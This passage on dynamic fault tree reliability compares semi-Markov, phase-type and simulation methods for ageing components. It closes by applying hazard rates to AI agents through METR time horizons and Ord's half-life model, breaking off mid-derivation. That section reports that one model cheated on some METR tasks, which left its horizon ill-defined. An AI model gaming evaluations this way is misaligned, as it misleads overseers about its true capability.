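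A semi-Markov model is therefore exact if every component that keeps running through a jump has an exponential lifetime. For the priority-AND gate, only input B must meet this condition. Input A can have any lifetime, because the gate can no longer fail if B fails first. Both inputs of an AND gate must meet the condition, since either may outlast the other. An OR gate fails as soon as one input does, so its inputs can have any lifetimes.

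### One clock for the mission

The opposite approach uses a Markov chain whose rates vary with the time since the mission started, a clock that never restarts. It is exact for AND gates, priority-AND gates and hot spares because their components all run from the start.

Frattini and colleagues note that if all the components have the same hazard h(t) and nobody repairs them, replacing time with the cumulative hazard H(t) reduces the equations to those of a chain with constant rates. For two fuel pumps at 8,000 hours, H is 1, so the earlier formula for the priority-AND gate with a = b = t = 1 gives the exact answer, 1 − e^(−1) − ½(1 − e^(−2)), or 20.0%. When this shortcut is unavailable, Frattini and colleagues divide the mission into short intervals and hold each rate constant at its midpoint value.

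NASA's Hybrid Automated Reliability Predictor, HARP, used a mission clock. Researchers at Duke and Clemson universities and NASA's Langley Research Center developed it in the 1980s. *The hybrid automated reliability predictor* (Dugan, Trivedi and colleagues, 1986) reports that HARP took a fault tree or a Markov chain as input and accepted exponential and Weibull lifetimes. Later versions added gates for priorities, cold spares, enforced sequences and functional dependencies, in which a trigger such as a lost power supply disables several components.

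HARP could not combine all of these with Weibull lifetimes. The user's guide, *HiRel* (Bavuso, Rothmann and colleagues, 1994), explains that a cold or warm Weibull spare needs a second clock, which starts when the spare takes over. HARP could not solve models with both kinds of clock, so a companion program, MCI-HARP, simulated them. Repairs cause the same difficulty because each repaired component needs its own clock. MCI-HARP could in principle handle repairs too, but nobody had yet used it for that.

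Even with a falling hazard, a cold Weibull spare improves reliability at least as much as a hot one if both have the same lifetime distribution in use. The guide suggests that the cold spare may improve it less, because it enters service when its hazard is highest. But a hot pair lasts only as long as its longer-lived component, while a cold pair lasts for the sum of the two lifetimes, which is never shorter. For k = 0.5, the hot pair has a 40% probability of failing by time η, and the cold pair 35%. A surviving hot spare does have a lower hazard than a new one, but a hot spare may fail before the primary does.

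HARP modeled recovery from faults separately because components fail after thousands of hours, while a fault-tolerant computer usually detects and isolates a fault within milliseconds or seconds. It calculated the outcome of each recovery in a small separate model and inserted the result into the main chain as an instantaneous branch. The recovery time could then have a non-exponential distribution without adding a clock to the main chain, but the method lost some accuracy when a second fault occurred during a recovery. For a system with two groups of three components on a 100-hour mission, the full model gave a failure probability of 5.04 × 10^(−10), and HARP's simplest option gave 6.08 × 10^(−10), about 21% too high.

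### One clock for each component

The general solution is to record the age of every running component as well as the state. These ages are called supplementary variables. If A and B have ages x and y and both work, the density p(t, x, y) of that situation satisfies

∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂x + ∂p/∂y = −(h_A(x) + h_B(y)) p.

Both ages advance at the same speed as time, and failures remove probability at a rate that depends on the ages. A component repaired to as good as new returns with age zero. A waiting warm spare's age can advance at α times the normal speed, as before. The equation is exact, but the computation needed to solve it grows quickly with the number of components. A grid with 200 ages per component has 40,000 cells for two components and 320 billion for five. A phase-type lifetime records the same information more coarsely.

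Markov regenerative processes need fewer clocks. They assume only that the process starts afresh at certain moments, called regeneration points, and allow other jumps to happen in between. Two kernels describe them. The global kernel K_ij(t) is the probability that the next regeneration point comes within time t and finds the process in state j, given that the last one found it in state i. The local kernel E_ij(t) is the probability that no regeneration point has occurred by time t and the process is in state j. In matrix form, the state probabilities V(t) satisfy

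V(t) = E(t) + ∫ K′(x) V(t − x) dx,

where K′ is the derivative of K. A semi-Markov process is the case in which every jump is a regeneration point.

For the priority-AND gate, we can choose B's failure as the next regeneration point after the start. A's failure is then an ordinary jump inside the cycle and does not reset anything. The local kernel entry for "A has failed, B works" is F_A(t) × S_B(t), and the global kernel entry for the failure of the gate is

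∫ F_A(x) f_B(x) dx,

with x from 0 to t. This is the probability that B fails at some time x and A has failed before then. It is exact for any two independent lifetimes, and gives 20.0% for the two fuel pumps.

In this small example, the only work is finding the kernels. The method saves more effort when one non-exponential component runs alongside many exponential ones. Between replacements of that component, the rest of the system follows an ordinary Markov chain, which a solver can handle. The method does not help with Frattini and colleagues' two ageing processors when repair makes a processor as good as new. When one processor is repaired, its partner has already aged, so after the start the running system never returns to a state in which all the ages are known.

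The table compares the three kinds of clock for lifetimes that are not exponential. The last column assumes a full set of supplementary variables.

| Case | Time since mission start | Time since last jump | Age of each component |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | exact | exact | exact |
| AND gate, hot spare | exact | not exact | exact |
| Priority-AND gate | exact | exact only if the second input is exponential | exact |
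| Cold spare | exact only if the spare is exponential | exact | exact |
| Warm spare | not exact | not exact | exact |
| Cold spare shared by two running primaries | not exact | not exact | exact |
| One component, repaired to as good as new | not exact | exact | exact |
| Two parallel components, repaired to as good as new | not exact | not exact | exact |

Neither simple clock works for a system with a shared spare, because when the first primary fails, the spare is new but the other primary is as old as the mission.

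### A five-state model for every gate

*A Hierarchical Approach for Dynamic Fault Trees Solution through Semi-Markov Process* (Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi, 2020) uses semi-Markov processes to avoid building a large Markov chain. Its universal gate has two inputs and five states: both inputs work, only the first works, only the second works, the gate has failed, and both inputs have failed without causing the gate to fail. The last state is for a priority-AND gate whose inputs failed in the wrong order.

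A few settings turn this model into a particular gate:

- The sequence factor is 0 if the second input cannot fail before the first, as with a cold spare.
- The priority factor is 0 if the wrong order of failures is harmless, as in a priority-AND gate, and 1 if both orders cause failure.
- The dormancy setting determines how the second input can fail while it waits.
- The switching factor is the probability that a spare takes over successfully.

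The same model can include a trigger that disables both inputs, such as a lost power supply, as another cause of failure. The trigger's clock restarts with the others after the first jump, so the result is exact only if it has a constant rate.

The method solves the tree from the bottom up. It computes the output distribution of each gate in the lowest layer and uses it as the lifetime distribution of an input to the layer above, repeating this until it reaches the top event. Static gates need only ordinary probability formulas, not the semi-Markov model. The solver handles one gate at a time, using at most five states, so the work grows in proportion to the number of gates.

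For the priority-AND gate, the printed equations first compute the probability that A fails before B, then apply B's full lifetime distribution, F_B(t), starting from A's failure. This is the fresh-start calculation from the first section, which gave 14.3% for the two fuel pumps instead of 20.0%. Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi say the result is precise when the second input is a simple event, even if the first is a whole subtree, but this is true only if the simple event is also exponential. A single pump that wears out is a simple event too, and the equations treat it as new when A fails.

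They make the same claim for AND gates. An exponential second input is not enough in the five-state model, because that input may fail first and leave an ageing subtree running. Multiplying the two failure probabilities avoids this problem.

### Exponential components do not prevent the error

Solving a tree layer by layer introduces non-exponential lifetimes even if every basic event is exponential. An OR gate over exponential components still has an exponential output, but an AND gate or a spare gate does not. Any of these outputs can become the second input of a priority-AND gate in the next layer.

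Aslansefat tests this with a cold spare gate and one other component under a priority-AND gate, all with exponential lifetimes. The layered method matches the full Markov chain over 100 hours when the spare gate is the first input, but overestimates reliability when the spare gate is the second.

The reason is that when the first input, A, fails, the spare gate may already be running on its spare. The fresh start then treats the failed primary as working again. Suppose A fails at a rate of 0.06 per hour, the primary at 0.07 and the spare at 0.08. In a third of the cases in which A fails before the spare gate, the spare is already in use. The full Markov chain has separate states for a gate running on its primary and a gate running on its spare, but the layered model does not distinguish them.

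The best-known numerical check by Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi does not test this weakness. It uses a priority-AND gate over two static gates with five exponential components each. An earlier solution used a Markov chain with 160 states and found a failure probability of 0.363 by 1,000 hours. The layered method gives 0.36302 with five states. That value matches a tree in which the first five components must all fail before any of the other five. In that tree, the second input is an OR gate over five exponential components, so its failure time is also exponential, with a rate of 0.0065 per hour, and restarting its clock makes no difference.

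A similar check on repairs uses a priority-AND gate. Its first input is an AND gate over two repairable components, and its second is a single exponential component. Over 700 hours, the results were very close to those of the full Markov chain, but Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi say they cannot guarantee this for other repairable trees.

### Repeated events

The layered method also assumes that a gate's inputs are independent. This is not true when the same basic event appears in two branches. Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi test such a tree, with nine components that each fail at a rate of 0.01 per hour, one of which appears twice. They compare their failure probabilities with those from Galileo, Yuge and Yanagi's 2008 method and a simulation:

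| Hours | Layered semi-Markov | Galileo | Yuge and Yanagi | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1953 | 0.2142 | 0.2565 | 0.2565 |
| 100 | 0.4515 | 0.4932 | 0.5996 | 0.5997 |
| 200 | 0.7823 | 0.8101 | 0.9011 | 0.9012 |
| 300 | 0.9217 | 0.9307 | 0.9721 | 0.9722 |

They take Galileo as the reference and conclude that their method is the most accurate of the other three. The table does not support this very well. Yuge and Yanagi's calculation and the simulation are different methods, yet they agree to within about 0.0002 at every time, so it is unlikely that both are wrong by the same amount. More likely, Galileo solved a slightly different tree or interpreted a gate differently. If the simulation is right, the layered method's result at 50 hours is 24% too low, not 9% as the comparison with Galileo suggests.

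The largest case study is an aircraft fuel distribution system with 12 basic events, which all have exponential lifetimes and appear a total of 22 times in the tree. At 500 hours, the layered method gives a failure probability of 0.590, compared with 0.556 from a Petri net and 0.529 from a Bayesian network. The layered result is the highest of the three, whereas it was the lowest in the nine-component tree. The three results converge as they approach 1. The two older methods give different results, so there is no exact value to compare against.

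For shared spares, the method needs another approximation. Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi redraw them as a load-sharing gate, in which each component can have one lifetime distribution before its partner fails and another afterwards. They apply this to a hypothetical cardiac assist system with two pumps and a shared backup. The failure probability after 100,000 hours is 0.3635, close to the 0.3650 from an earlier Bayesian network. Their largest model has 5 states, compared with 8 in Galileo and 36 in Coral, a tool that combines small Markov models. Again, all the components have exponential lifetimes, so their ages don't affect the result.

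### The Weibull example

Only one of the published examples has non-exponential basic events. Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi reuse the ten-component tree, giving three components in the second input Weibull lifetimes with k = 0.1 and η = 20 hours. Their hazard falls very steeply with time. More than half of such components fail within the first hour, but 27% are still working after 300 hours.

The fresh start should matter a great deal here. Components that survive until the first input fails have become very reliable, and treating them as new would return them to the high failure rate of their first hour. Solving the printed equations gives a failure probability of about 1.7% at 300 hours, compared with about 0.8% when the components keep their true ages.

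In the published plot, the semi-Markov curve coincides with the curve from an algebraic method by Merle and colleagues, and both stay below 0.9%. The plotted results therefore fit the exact calculation, not the printed equations, so the program behind the plot probably used a formula that kept the ages. The match is good evidence for that formula, but it does not show that a semi-Markov process with a restarting clock is accurate for Weibull lifetimes. By the paper's rule, the result should have been only approximate, because the second input is a gate over five components.

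A layered calculation can handle this gate correctly by integrating F_A(x) × f_B(x). This needs only the output distributions of the two inputs, which the method has already computed. Using this integral for every priority-AND gate with independent inputs would remove the restart error without adding states. It would not help with repeated events. It also would not help with a warm spare that is itself a subtree, because the subtree's deterioration while waiting depends on which of its components have failed.

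Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi acknowledge in their conclusion that semi-Markov processes are limited when several events with general distributions run concurrently, and they suggest using Markov regenerative processes or phases instead.

### Shared loads, repair policies and control systems

*Investigating dynamic reliability and availability through state-space models* (Distefano, Longo and Trivedi, 2012) uses phases and renewal theory for several cases in which components affect each other. In load sharing, for example, when one of two pumps fails, the other must carry the full load, and its hazard jumps. If that pump is subject to wear, its new hazard depends on both the heavier load and the wear it has already suffered, so a clock that starts at the first failure is not enough. The paper also covers common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components, and different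 repair policies. *Non-markovian state-space models in dependability evaluation* (Distefano and Trivedi, 2013) brings renewal, semi-Markov and Markov regenerative processes into one framework, alongside phase-type expansion.

Digital control systems are a more natural use for the semi-Markov clock. A nuclear plant's feedwater controller maintains the water level by sending commands to a valve. A US report, NUREG/CR-6942, modelled the valve controller as a Markov chain, which makes the time between outputs exponential. This poorly describes a controller that sends outputs at nearly regular intervals. Veeramany and Pandey, in *Reliability Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, replace the chain with a semi-Markov process so that the time to the next output can follow another distribution. Each wait for an output begins when the previous wait ends, so the state clock measures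 the wait correctly, provided that the hardware faults that can occur in the meantime have constant rates.

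## How far the methods differ on the same small systems

Suppose every component has a Weibull lifetime with k = 2 and a mean of 1,000 hours, so that its hazard rises in proportion to its age. The mission lasts 100 hours, and nobody repairs anything. The scale η is 1,000/Γ(1.5), or 1,128 hours, and a new component fails during the mission with probability

F(100) = 1 − e^(−(100/1,128)²) = 0.00782.

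An exponential lifetime with the same mean gives 1 − e^(−0.1) = 0.0952, about 12 times the correct value. A four-phase Erlang gives 0.00078, about a tenth of the correct value, although its squared coefficient of variation (0.25) is close to the Weibull's (0.273). Lu and colleagues' rounding rule would also give four phases. Tijms's mixture, which passes through three phases with probability 19% and four with probability 81%, has exactly the right mean and variance but gives 0.00185, about a quarter of the correct value. The two-phase Erlang comes closest, at 0.0175, or 2.2 times the correct value, even though its variance is far too high.

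### Why the early failures go wrong

These errors come from how each distribution function rises from zero. Write u for the mission length divided by the mean life. When u is small:

- the Weibull has F ≈ 0.785u²
- the exponential has F ≈ u
- the two-phase Erlang has F ≈ 2u²
- Tijms's mixture has F ≈ 1.76u³
- the four-phase Erlang has F ≈ 10.7u⁴

A component with four phases in a row fails only after four jumps, and the probability of four jumps in a short time t is proportional to t⁴. In general, the power of t is the number of jumps on the shortest route to failure. The two-phase Erlang has the right power but the wrong coefficient, so as missions get shorter its error approaches a factor of about 2.5, while the other errors grow without limit.

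The table gives each model's failure probability divided by the exact one.

| Mission | Exact probability | Exponential | Two-phase Erlang | Tijms's mixture | Four-phase Erlang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.0000785 | 127 | 2.5 | 0.023 | 0.0013 |
| 100 hours | 0.00782 | 12 | 2.2 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 500 hours | 0.178 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.544 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

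The mean and variance depend mostly on lifetimes of several hundred hours or more, but only the first 0.8% of failures occur within a 100-hour mission. By 1,000 hours the order has reversed, and the two fits that match the variance best are the most accurate.

The exponential distribution makes this component look worse than it is, which may lead a designer to add an unnecessary spare, whereas the four-phase Erlang makes it look ten times safer than it is.

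### A cold spare

A cold spare gate with one spare fails when the sum of two lifetimes is less than the mission time. Its exact failure probability is the integral of f(s)F(100 − s) over s from 0 to 100, which is 1.02 × 10^(−5). Exponential lifetimes give 4.68 × 10^(−3), 457 times too high. With four-phase Erlang lifetimes, the gate fails only after eight jumps, and the probability is 1.1 × 10^(−8), about 900 times too low.

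The error of the single component enters twice, once for each lifetime. There is also a further factor, because the second lifetime must fit into the time left by the first. If F(t) ≈ at^m for small t, the integral becomes

a² m ∫ s^(m−1) (T − s)^m ds = F(T)² / C(2m, m),

where T is the mission time, s runs from 0 to T, and C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. This divisor is 2 for the exponential, 6 for the Weibull with k = 2 and 70 for the four-phase Erlang. The exponential's error should therefore be about 12.2² × 6/2, or 444, close to the actual 457. For the four-phase Erlang, the same estimate is about 1,200. It is less accurate because each phase lasts only 250 hours on average, so a 100-hour mission isn't very short by comparison.

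Each additional spare multiplies the error. With two cold spares, the exact failure probability is about 5.4 × 10^(−9), but the exponential model gives 1.5 × 10^(−4), about 29,000 times too high.

### Two inputs ageing together

In a priority-AND gate with two of these components, both age from the start of the mission. They are identical, so half of the cases in which both fail have the right order, and the exact probability is

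½ F(100)² = 3.06 × 10^(−5).

A phase-type model also gives half the square of its own F(100), so its error factor is the square of the error factor for a single component. The exponential result is therefore 148 times too high, and the four-phase Erlang result is about 100 times too low.

A semi-Markov model can use the correct Weibull distribution, but it restarts the second component's clock when the first one fails. The resulting probability is 1.02 × 10^(−5), about a third of the exact value. It is almost the same as the cold spare's probability, because a component treated as new when the first one fails is in effect a cold spare.

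The size of the restart error follows from the same short-mission approximation. The exact probability is

∫ a k s^(k−1) (aT^k − as^k) ds = ½ a² T^(2k).

With a restarted clock, the last factor becomes a(T − s)^k, and the integral is a²T^(2k)/C(2k, k), as for the cold spare. The exact probability is therefore larger by a factor of

C(2k, k) / 2.

The factor is 1 for k = 1, 3 for k = 2, 10 for k = 3 and 35 for k = 4. For fractional k, the gamma function replaces the factorials, and k = 1.5 gives 1.7. The scale η cancels, so the factor stays the same even if one component lasts much longer than the other, provided the mission is short compared with both lifetimes.

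If the shape parameters differ, with j for the first input and k for the second, the factor becomes C(j + k − 1, j). It equals 1 when the second input is exponential (k = 1), as it should, and k when only the first input is exponential (j = 1). For a priority-AND gate with three inputs, each with shape parameter 2, restarting every clock at each failure makes the result 15 times too low.

Simulation can avoid this error. In the model of Monti and colleagues, each basic event has its own clock, and when one component fails, the others' clocks keep running.

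### Fitting to the mission instead of the mean

The large errors of the exponential and phase-type models come partly from what the analyst chose to match. Suppose an analyst ignores the mean life and chooses a constant failure rate that gives F(100) = 0.00782. The rate is 0.0000785 per hour, which corresponds to a mean life of about 12,700 hours. That is far too long for this component, but the results at 100 hours are exact for the single component, the hot spare and the priority-AND gate. The result for the cold spare is 3 times too high, compared with 457 times when the rate is matched to the mean life.

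A distribution with more phases can match both the mean and the failure probability over the mission. For example, a component could pass through two phases with probability 10.3%, four with probability 31.5% and five with probability 58.2%, where each phase lasts 229 hours on average. This lifetime has the right mean, variance and F(100). The few components that fail after only two phases provide the early failures that the four-phase Erlang lacks. The cold spare's error falls to 18%.

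| Model | One component | Cold spare | Priority-AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 7,823 | 10.2 | 30.6 |
| Exponential, same mean | 95,163 | 4,679 | 4,528 |
| Two-phase Erlang | 17,523 | 57 | 154 |
| Tijms's mixture | 1,852 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| Four-phase Erlang | 776 | 0.011 | 0.30 |
| Weibull with restarted clock | 7,823 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Exponential, matched at 100 hours | 7,823 | 31 | 30.6 |
| Five phases, matched at 100 hours | 7,823 | 12 | 30.6 |

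The table gives failures per million 100-hour missions.

An exponential distribution matched to a component's failure probability at one mission time is reliable only near that time. When matched at 100 hours, it gives a 7.6% chance of failure by 1,000 hours, but the true figure is 54%. The five-phase lifetime gives 55% because it also has the right mean and variance.

### A mission as long as the mean life

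The methods come much closer on a 1,000-hour mission, with one exception:

| Model | One component | Cold spare | Priority-AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 54.4% | 7.6% | 14.8% |
| Exponential, same mean | 63.2% | 26.4% | 20.0% |
| Two-phase Erlang | 59.4% | 14.3% | 17.6% |
| Tijms's mixture | 56.7% | 6.2% | 16.1% |
| Four-phase Erlang | 56.7% | 5.1% | 16.0% |
| Weibull with restarted clock | 54.4% | 7.6% | 6.6% |

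On the longer mission, the exponential model's result for the priority-AND gate is now only 35% too high, and the restarted Weibull is now the least accurate model, giving less than half the exact value. On the short mission, the restarted Weibull was far more accurate than the exponential. The restart error shrinks slowly as missions lengthen and disappears only once nearly all the components have failed, when the restarted and exact results both approach 50%.

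The exponential is still inaccurate for the cold spare, giving 3.5 times the exact value. The gate fails within 1,000 hours only if the two lifetimes add up to less than that, so they must average less than 500 hours. A mission that is long compared with one component's lifetime may therefore still be short compared with the combined lifetimes of a component and its spares.

For a single component, the exponential overestimates the risk of failure until it crosses the Weibull at 1,273 hours, and underestimates the risk after that.

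### A falling hazard reverses the errors

With k = 0.5 and again a mean of 1,000 hours and a 100-hour mission, the scale is 500 hours and the exact failure probability is 1 − e^(−√0.2), or 36%. Many components fail early, while a few last for many thousands of hours and raise the mean. The exponential still gives 9.5%, just over a quarter of the exact value.

A mixture of two exponentials can match the Weibull's mean and variance. If each branch contributes half of the mean, 91% of the components have a mean life of 551 hours and the rest have one of 5,449 hours. The failure probability is then 15%, still less than half of the exact figure. The Weibull's hazard is infinite at time zero, and neither of the two branches fitted to the moments is fast enough to reproduce this. The three-branch mixture that Feldmann and Whitt's method produced earlier for k = ½, rescaled to 500 hours, gives 40%,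 because its fastest branch represents the early failures.

For the gates, redundancy again increases the error. The exact probability for a cold spare gate is 10.9%, but the exponential model gives 0.47%, about 1/23 of that. For the priority-AND gate, the exact probability is 6.5%, and restarting the second clock gives 9.1%. The restart now overestimates the risk, as expected for a falling hazard. For very short missions, the ratio of the exact to the restarted probability is C(2k, k)/2, which is 0.64 at k = 0.5, so the restarted result would be 57% too high.

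An analyst who uses an exponential distribution as a conservative assumption needs to know that the hazard rate rises over time. If it falls, the exponential model leaves out most of the early failures.

### Simulation as a check

Integrals are practical for two components, but a larger tree usually needs simulation. Porotsky (2016), in *Rare-Event Estimation for Dynamic Fault Trees*, gives simple rules for turning randomly drawn lifetimes into a gate's failure time, whatever the distributions. For OR, AND and priority-AND gates, the rules follow directly from the gates' definitions. For a spare gate with dormancy factor α, let x be the primary's lifetime and y the time the spare would last in full use. The gate fails at x if y < αx, and otherwise at

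(1 − α)x + y.

A spare that still works at time x has y − αx of its life left, and adding this to x gives the formula. The spare keeps its wear, as in the two-phase example, so the rule has no restart error.

The difficulty is the number of runs. Estimating the 3.06 × 10^(−5) of the priority-AND gate to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about 12.6 million direct runs. Porotsky therefore uses importance sampling, which draws lifetimes from a distribution with more early failures and gives each run a weight to correct for this. The method proceeds as follows:

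1. Choose a number D above 1 and shorten every component's time scale until its probability of surviving the mission is divided by D.
2. Simulate 1,000 trial runs. If fewer than 10 or more than 100 end in system failure, adjust D and try again.
3. Simulate the main runs, usually 100,000. Weight each run by the product, over its components, of the true probability density of the drawn failure time divided by the density used for drawing it.
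4. For a component that outlasts the mission, use the ratio of the two survival probabilities instead, because the exact time of a later failure cannot affect the result.

With D = 1.5 in the example, 34% of the Weibull components fail during the mission, and the priority-AND gate fails in about 57 of every 1,000 trial runs. The weights then vary little enough that about 6,500 runs give the same precision as the 12.6 million direct runs.

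Porotsky's own test is a tree with four components whose mean lifetimes are 1,000 to 4,000 times the mission length. The estimated failure probability was 3.2 × 10^(−14), with a 99.9% confidence interval from 3.0 to 3.4 × 10^(−14). A billion direct runs produced no system failures, because only about one is expected in 31 trillion runs. All four lifetimes are exponential, so the test demonstrates the gain in speed but does not check the method on components that age.

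### Comparisons on larger trees

The most direct published test with Weibull components is in *A Hybrid Modular Approach for Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis* (Kabir, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2020). Its tree is nearly identical to the ten-component Weibull example of Aslansefat and Latif-Shabgahi. Kabir and colleagues simulated the tree 10 million times, and the results matched Merle and colleagues' algebraic solution over 300 hours. With a failure probability near 0.8%, the standard error of so many runs is only about 0.003 percentage points. A restarted clock would roughly double the result, so the simulation could easily have detected it.

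For large trees, Kabir and colleagues solve independent subtrees separately. When a static subtree feeds a dynamic gate, they convert its failure probability into a failure rate and replace it with a single component. Like the exponential matched at 100 hours, this replacement gives the subtree the right probability of failing by the end of the mission but can change when the failures happen. The timing stays the same for an OR gate over exponential components, but an AND gate over two of them has a failure probability that rises as t². If a constant rate replaces this AND gate under a priority-AND gate whose other input is exponential, the result for a short mission is 50% too high when the AND gate is the first input and 25% too low when it is the second.

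The published error is much smaller for the first test tree. The modular calculation gave a failure probability of 0.028956, compared with 0.028969 from a Petri net of the whole tree, a difference of 0.04%. The error introduced by the replacement evidently depends on which subtrees a tree contains and where they are.

A Weibull is a better replacement for a subtree, because its shape parameter can follow the rise in the failure probability. Chiacchio, Cacioppo and colleagues tested a composition algorithm based on this distribution in *A Weibull-based compositional approach for hierarchical dynamic fault trees* (2013). The algorithm extends the usual division into independent modules to trees of non-repairable components with general lifetime distributions. For the AND gate just described, a Weibull with k = 2 would remove both the 50% and the 25% error on a short mission. A Weibull would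 be less suitable for a priority-AND module over a long period, because such a module may never fail, whereas a Weibull component always fails eventually.

Chiacchio and colleagues checked their algorithm by both simulation and analysis. Kabir and colleagues later re-solved one of the Chiacchio group's examples, a subsystem of a real industrial plant, for missions of up to 9,000 hours. They describe their results as consistent with the original ones, but compare them only on a plotted curve, which would not reveal a large relative error in a very small probability.

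Manno's *Reliability Modelling of Complex Systems* reprints an earlier paper by the same group on an accident in an alkylation plant, a type of oil refinery unit. The group built a spreadsheet simulation to measure the approximations that arise when one dynamic gate feeds another. The simulated and analytical results for the accident agreed well.

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence that their results are correct when both may interpret the tree in the same way. On the nine-component tree with a repeated event, Kabir and colleagues' results almost match Galileo's, but Galileo's differ from those of Yuge and Yanagi and of a simulation, which agree with each other.

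### Choosing a method

*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), a comparison of methods for assessing safety systems, rates multi-phase Markov models as "not adapted" to Weibull and normal lifetimes and gives stochastic Petri nets a "good ability" to handle them. The small examples suggest, however, that a Markov chain with phases can be accurate as long as the phases reproduce the failures expected within the mission.

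Mission length relative to mean life is the first thing to check. For a short mission of length t and a mean life M, the exponential with the same mean differs from a Weibull by a factor of about

(M/t)^(k−1) / Γ(1 + 1/k)^k.

For the fuel pumps from the earlier examples, with k = 1.5 and a mission of 1% of the mean life, the mean-matched exponential overestimates the failure probability by a factor of about 12. With two redundant pumps, the factor is well over 100. An analyst can calculate this factor before building any model, and use the exponential if the factor is close enough to 1 for the purpose.

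A semi-Markov model suits a cold spare when no other components are ageing. When several components age at the same time, the analyst can integrate directly for a single gate, use phase-type distributions fitted over the mission time for a tree of moderate size, or simulate a large tree.

The data may limit the accuracy more than the method does. With ten observed failures and an estimated k of 1.5, the 95% range for k was roughly 0.9 to 2.4. For a component with a mean life of 1,000 hours, the ends of this range give failure probabilities of 12% and 0.3% on a 100-hour mission, a factor of about 41. For a priority-AND gate with two such components, the factor is about 1,700, larger than any error that the choice of method caused on that gate.

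## Does an AI agent's failure rate stay constant, fall or rise during a task?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. It has no operating hours in the sense that a pump does. Elapsed time is a poor substitute, because it depends on how fast a provider's computers run the model. Three other clocks are possible:

- **Human task minutes:** the time a skilled person needs for the same task.
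- **Steps or turns:** the number of actions the agent has taken, or of messages it has answered.
- **Tokens of context:** the amount of text the model has in front of it, counted in word fragments, including its own earlier output.

The first clock describes the task, and the other two describe the run. Most of the evidence on agents' hazard rates uses the first.

### How METR measures time horizons

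METR is a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the human task time at which a model succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describe the current procedure:

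1. Skilled people attempt each of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. There are typically about four attempts per task, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks these times are missing or unusable, and METR uses an expert's value.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time. A program scores each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
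3. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success probability p as a function of human time t:

   ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

4. The 50% horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

An agent's time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task, because some are much harder for it than others. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

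METR counts only coherent pieces of work as long tasks. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Debugging a complex system for many hours counts as a long task, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only given the earlier ones.

Analysts estimate the hazard rate indirectly from these data by treating the success rate on tasks of length t as the survival function S(t). METR records whether a run succeeded but not when it went wrong, so analysts must assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a separate one-hour task.

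### Where the measurements stand

GPT-4, from 2023, has an estimated horizon of four minutes. In early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR's task suite has few very long tasks and that the times people take on them are more often guesses. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable.

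METR's task suite no longer measures newer models well. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. That month, METR also could not give a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert lists the horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. A hazard rate for this model would depend just as heavily on what counts as a failure.

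*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results for public models in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models were weaker on tasks that needed judgment than on coding. For example, METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful.

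The growth in horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

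Whether the hazard is constant has to be inferred from the shape of the success curve, especially for very short and very long tasks, where METR has the least information. It can't be inferred from the horizon or its growth.

### A constant hazard per human minute

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed the simplest shape. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate is then exponential in task length, and its 50% horizon is a half-life:

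S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord explains this by modelling a task as a chain of subtasks. If a task has N subtasks, each with an independent success probability q, and one failure ruins the whole task, the task succeeds with probability q^N. In fault tree terms, task failure is the output of an OR gate over subtask failures. The subtasks can differ in length, but a 20-minute subtask must be as risky as 20 one-minute subtasks together, so that it doesn't matter how finely we divide the task. The model also requires that agents rarely recover from their mistakes, since a repaired mistake would not ruin the task.

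The half-life fixes the horizon at every other success rate. The time at which success falls to p is

T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

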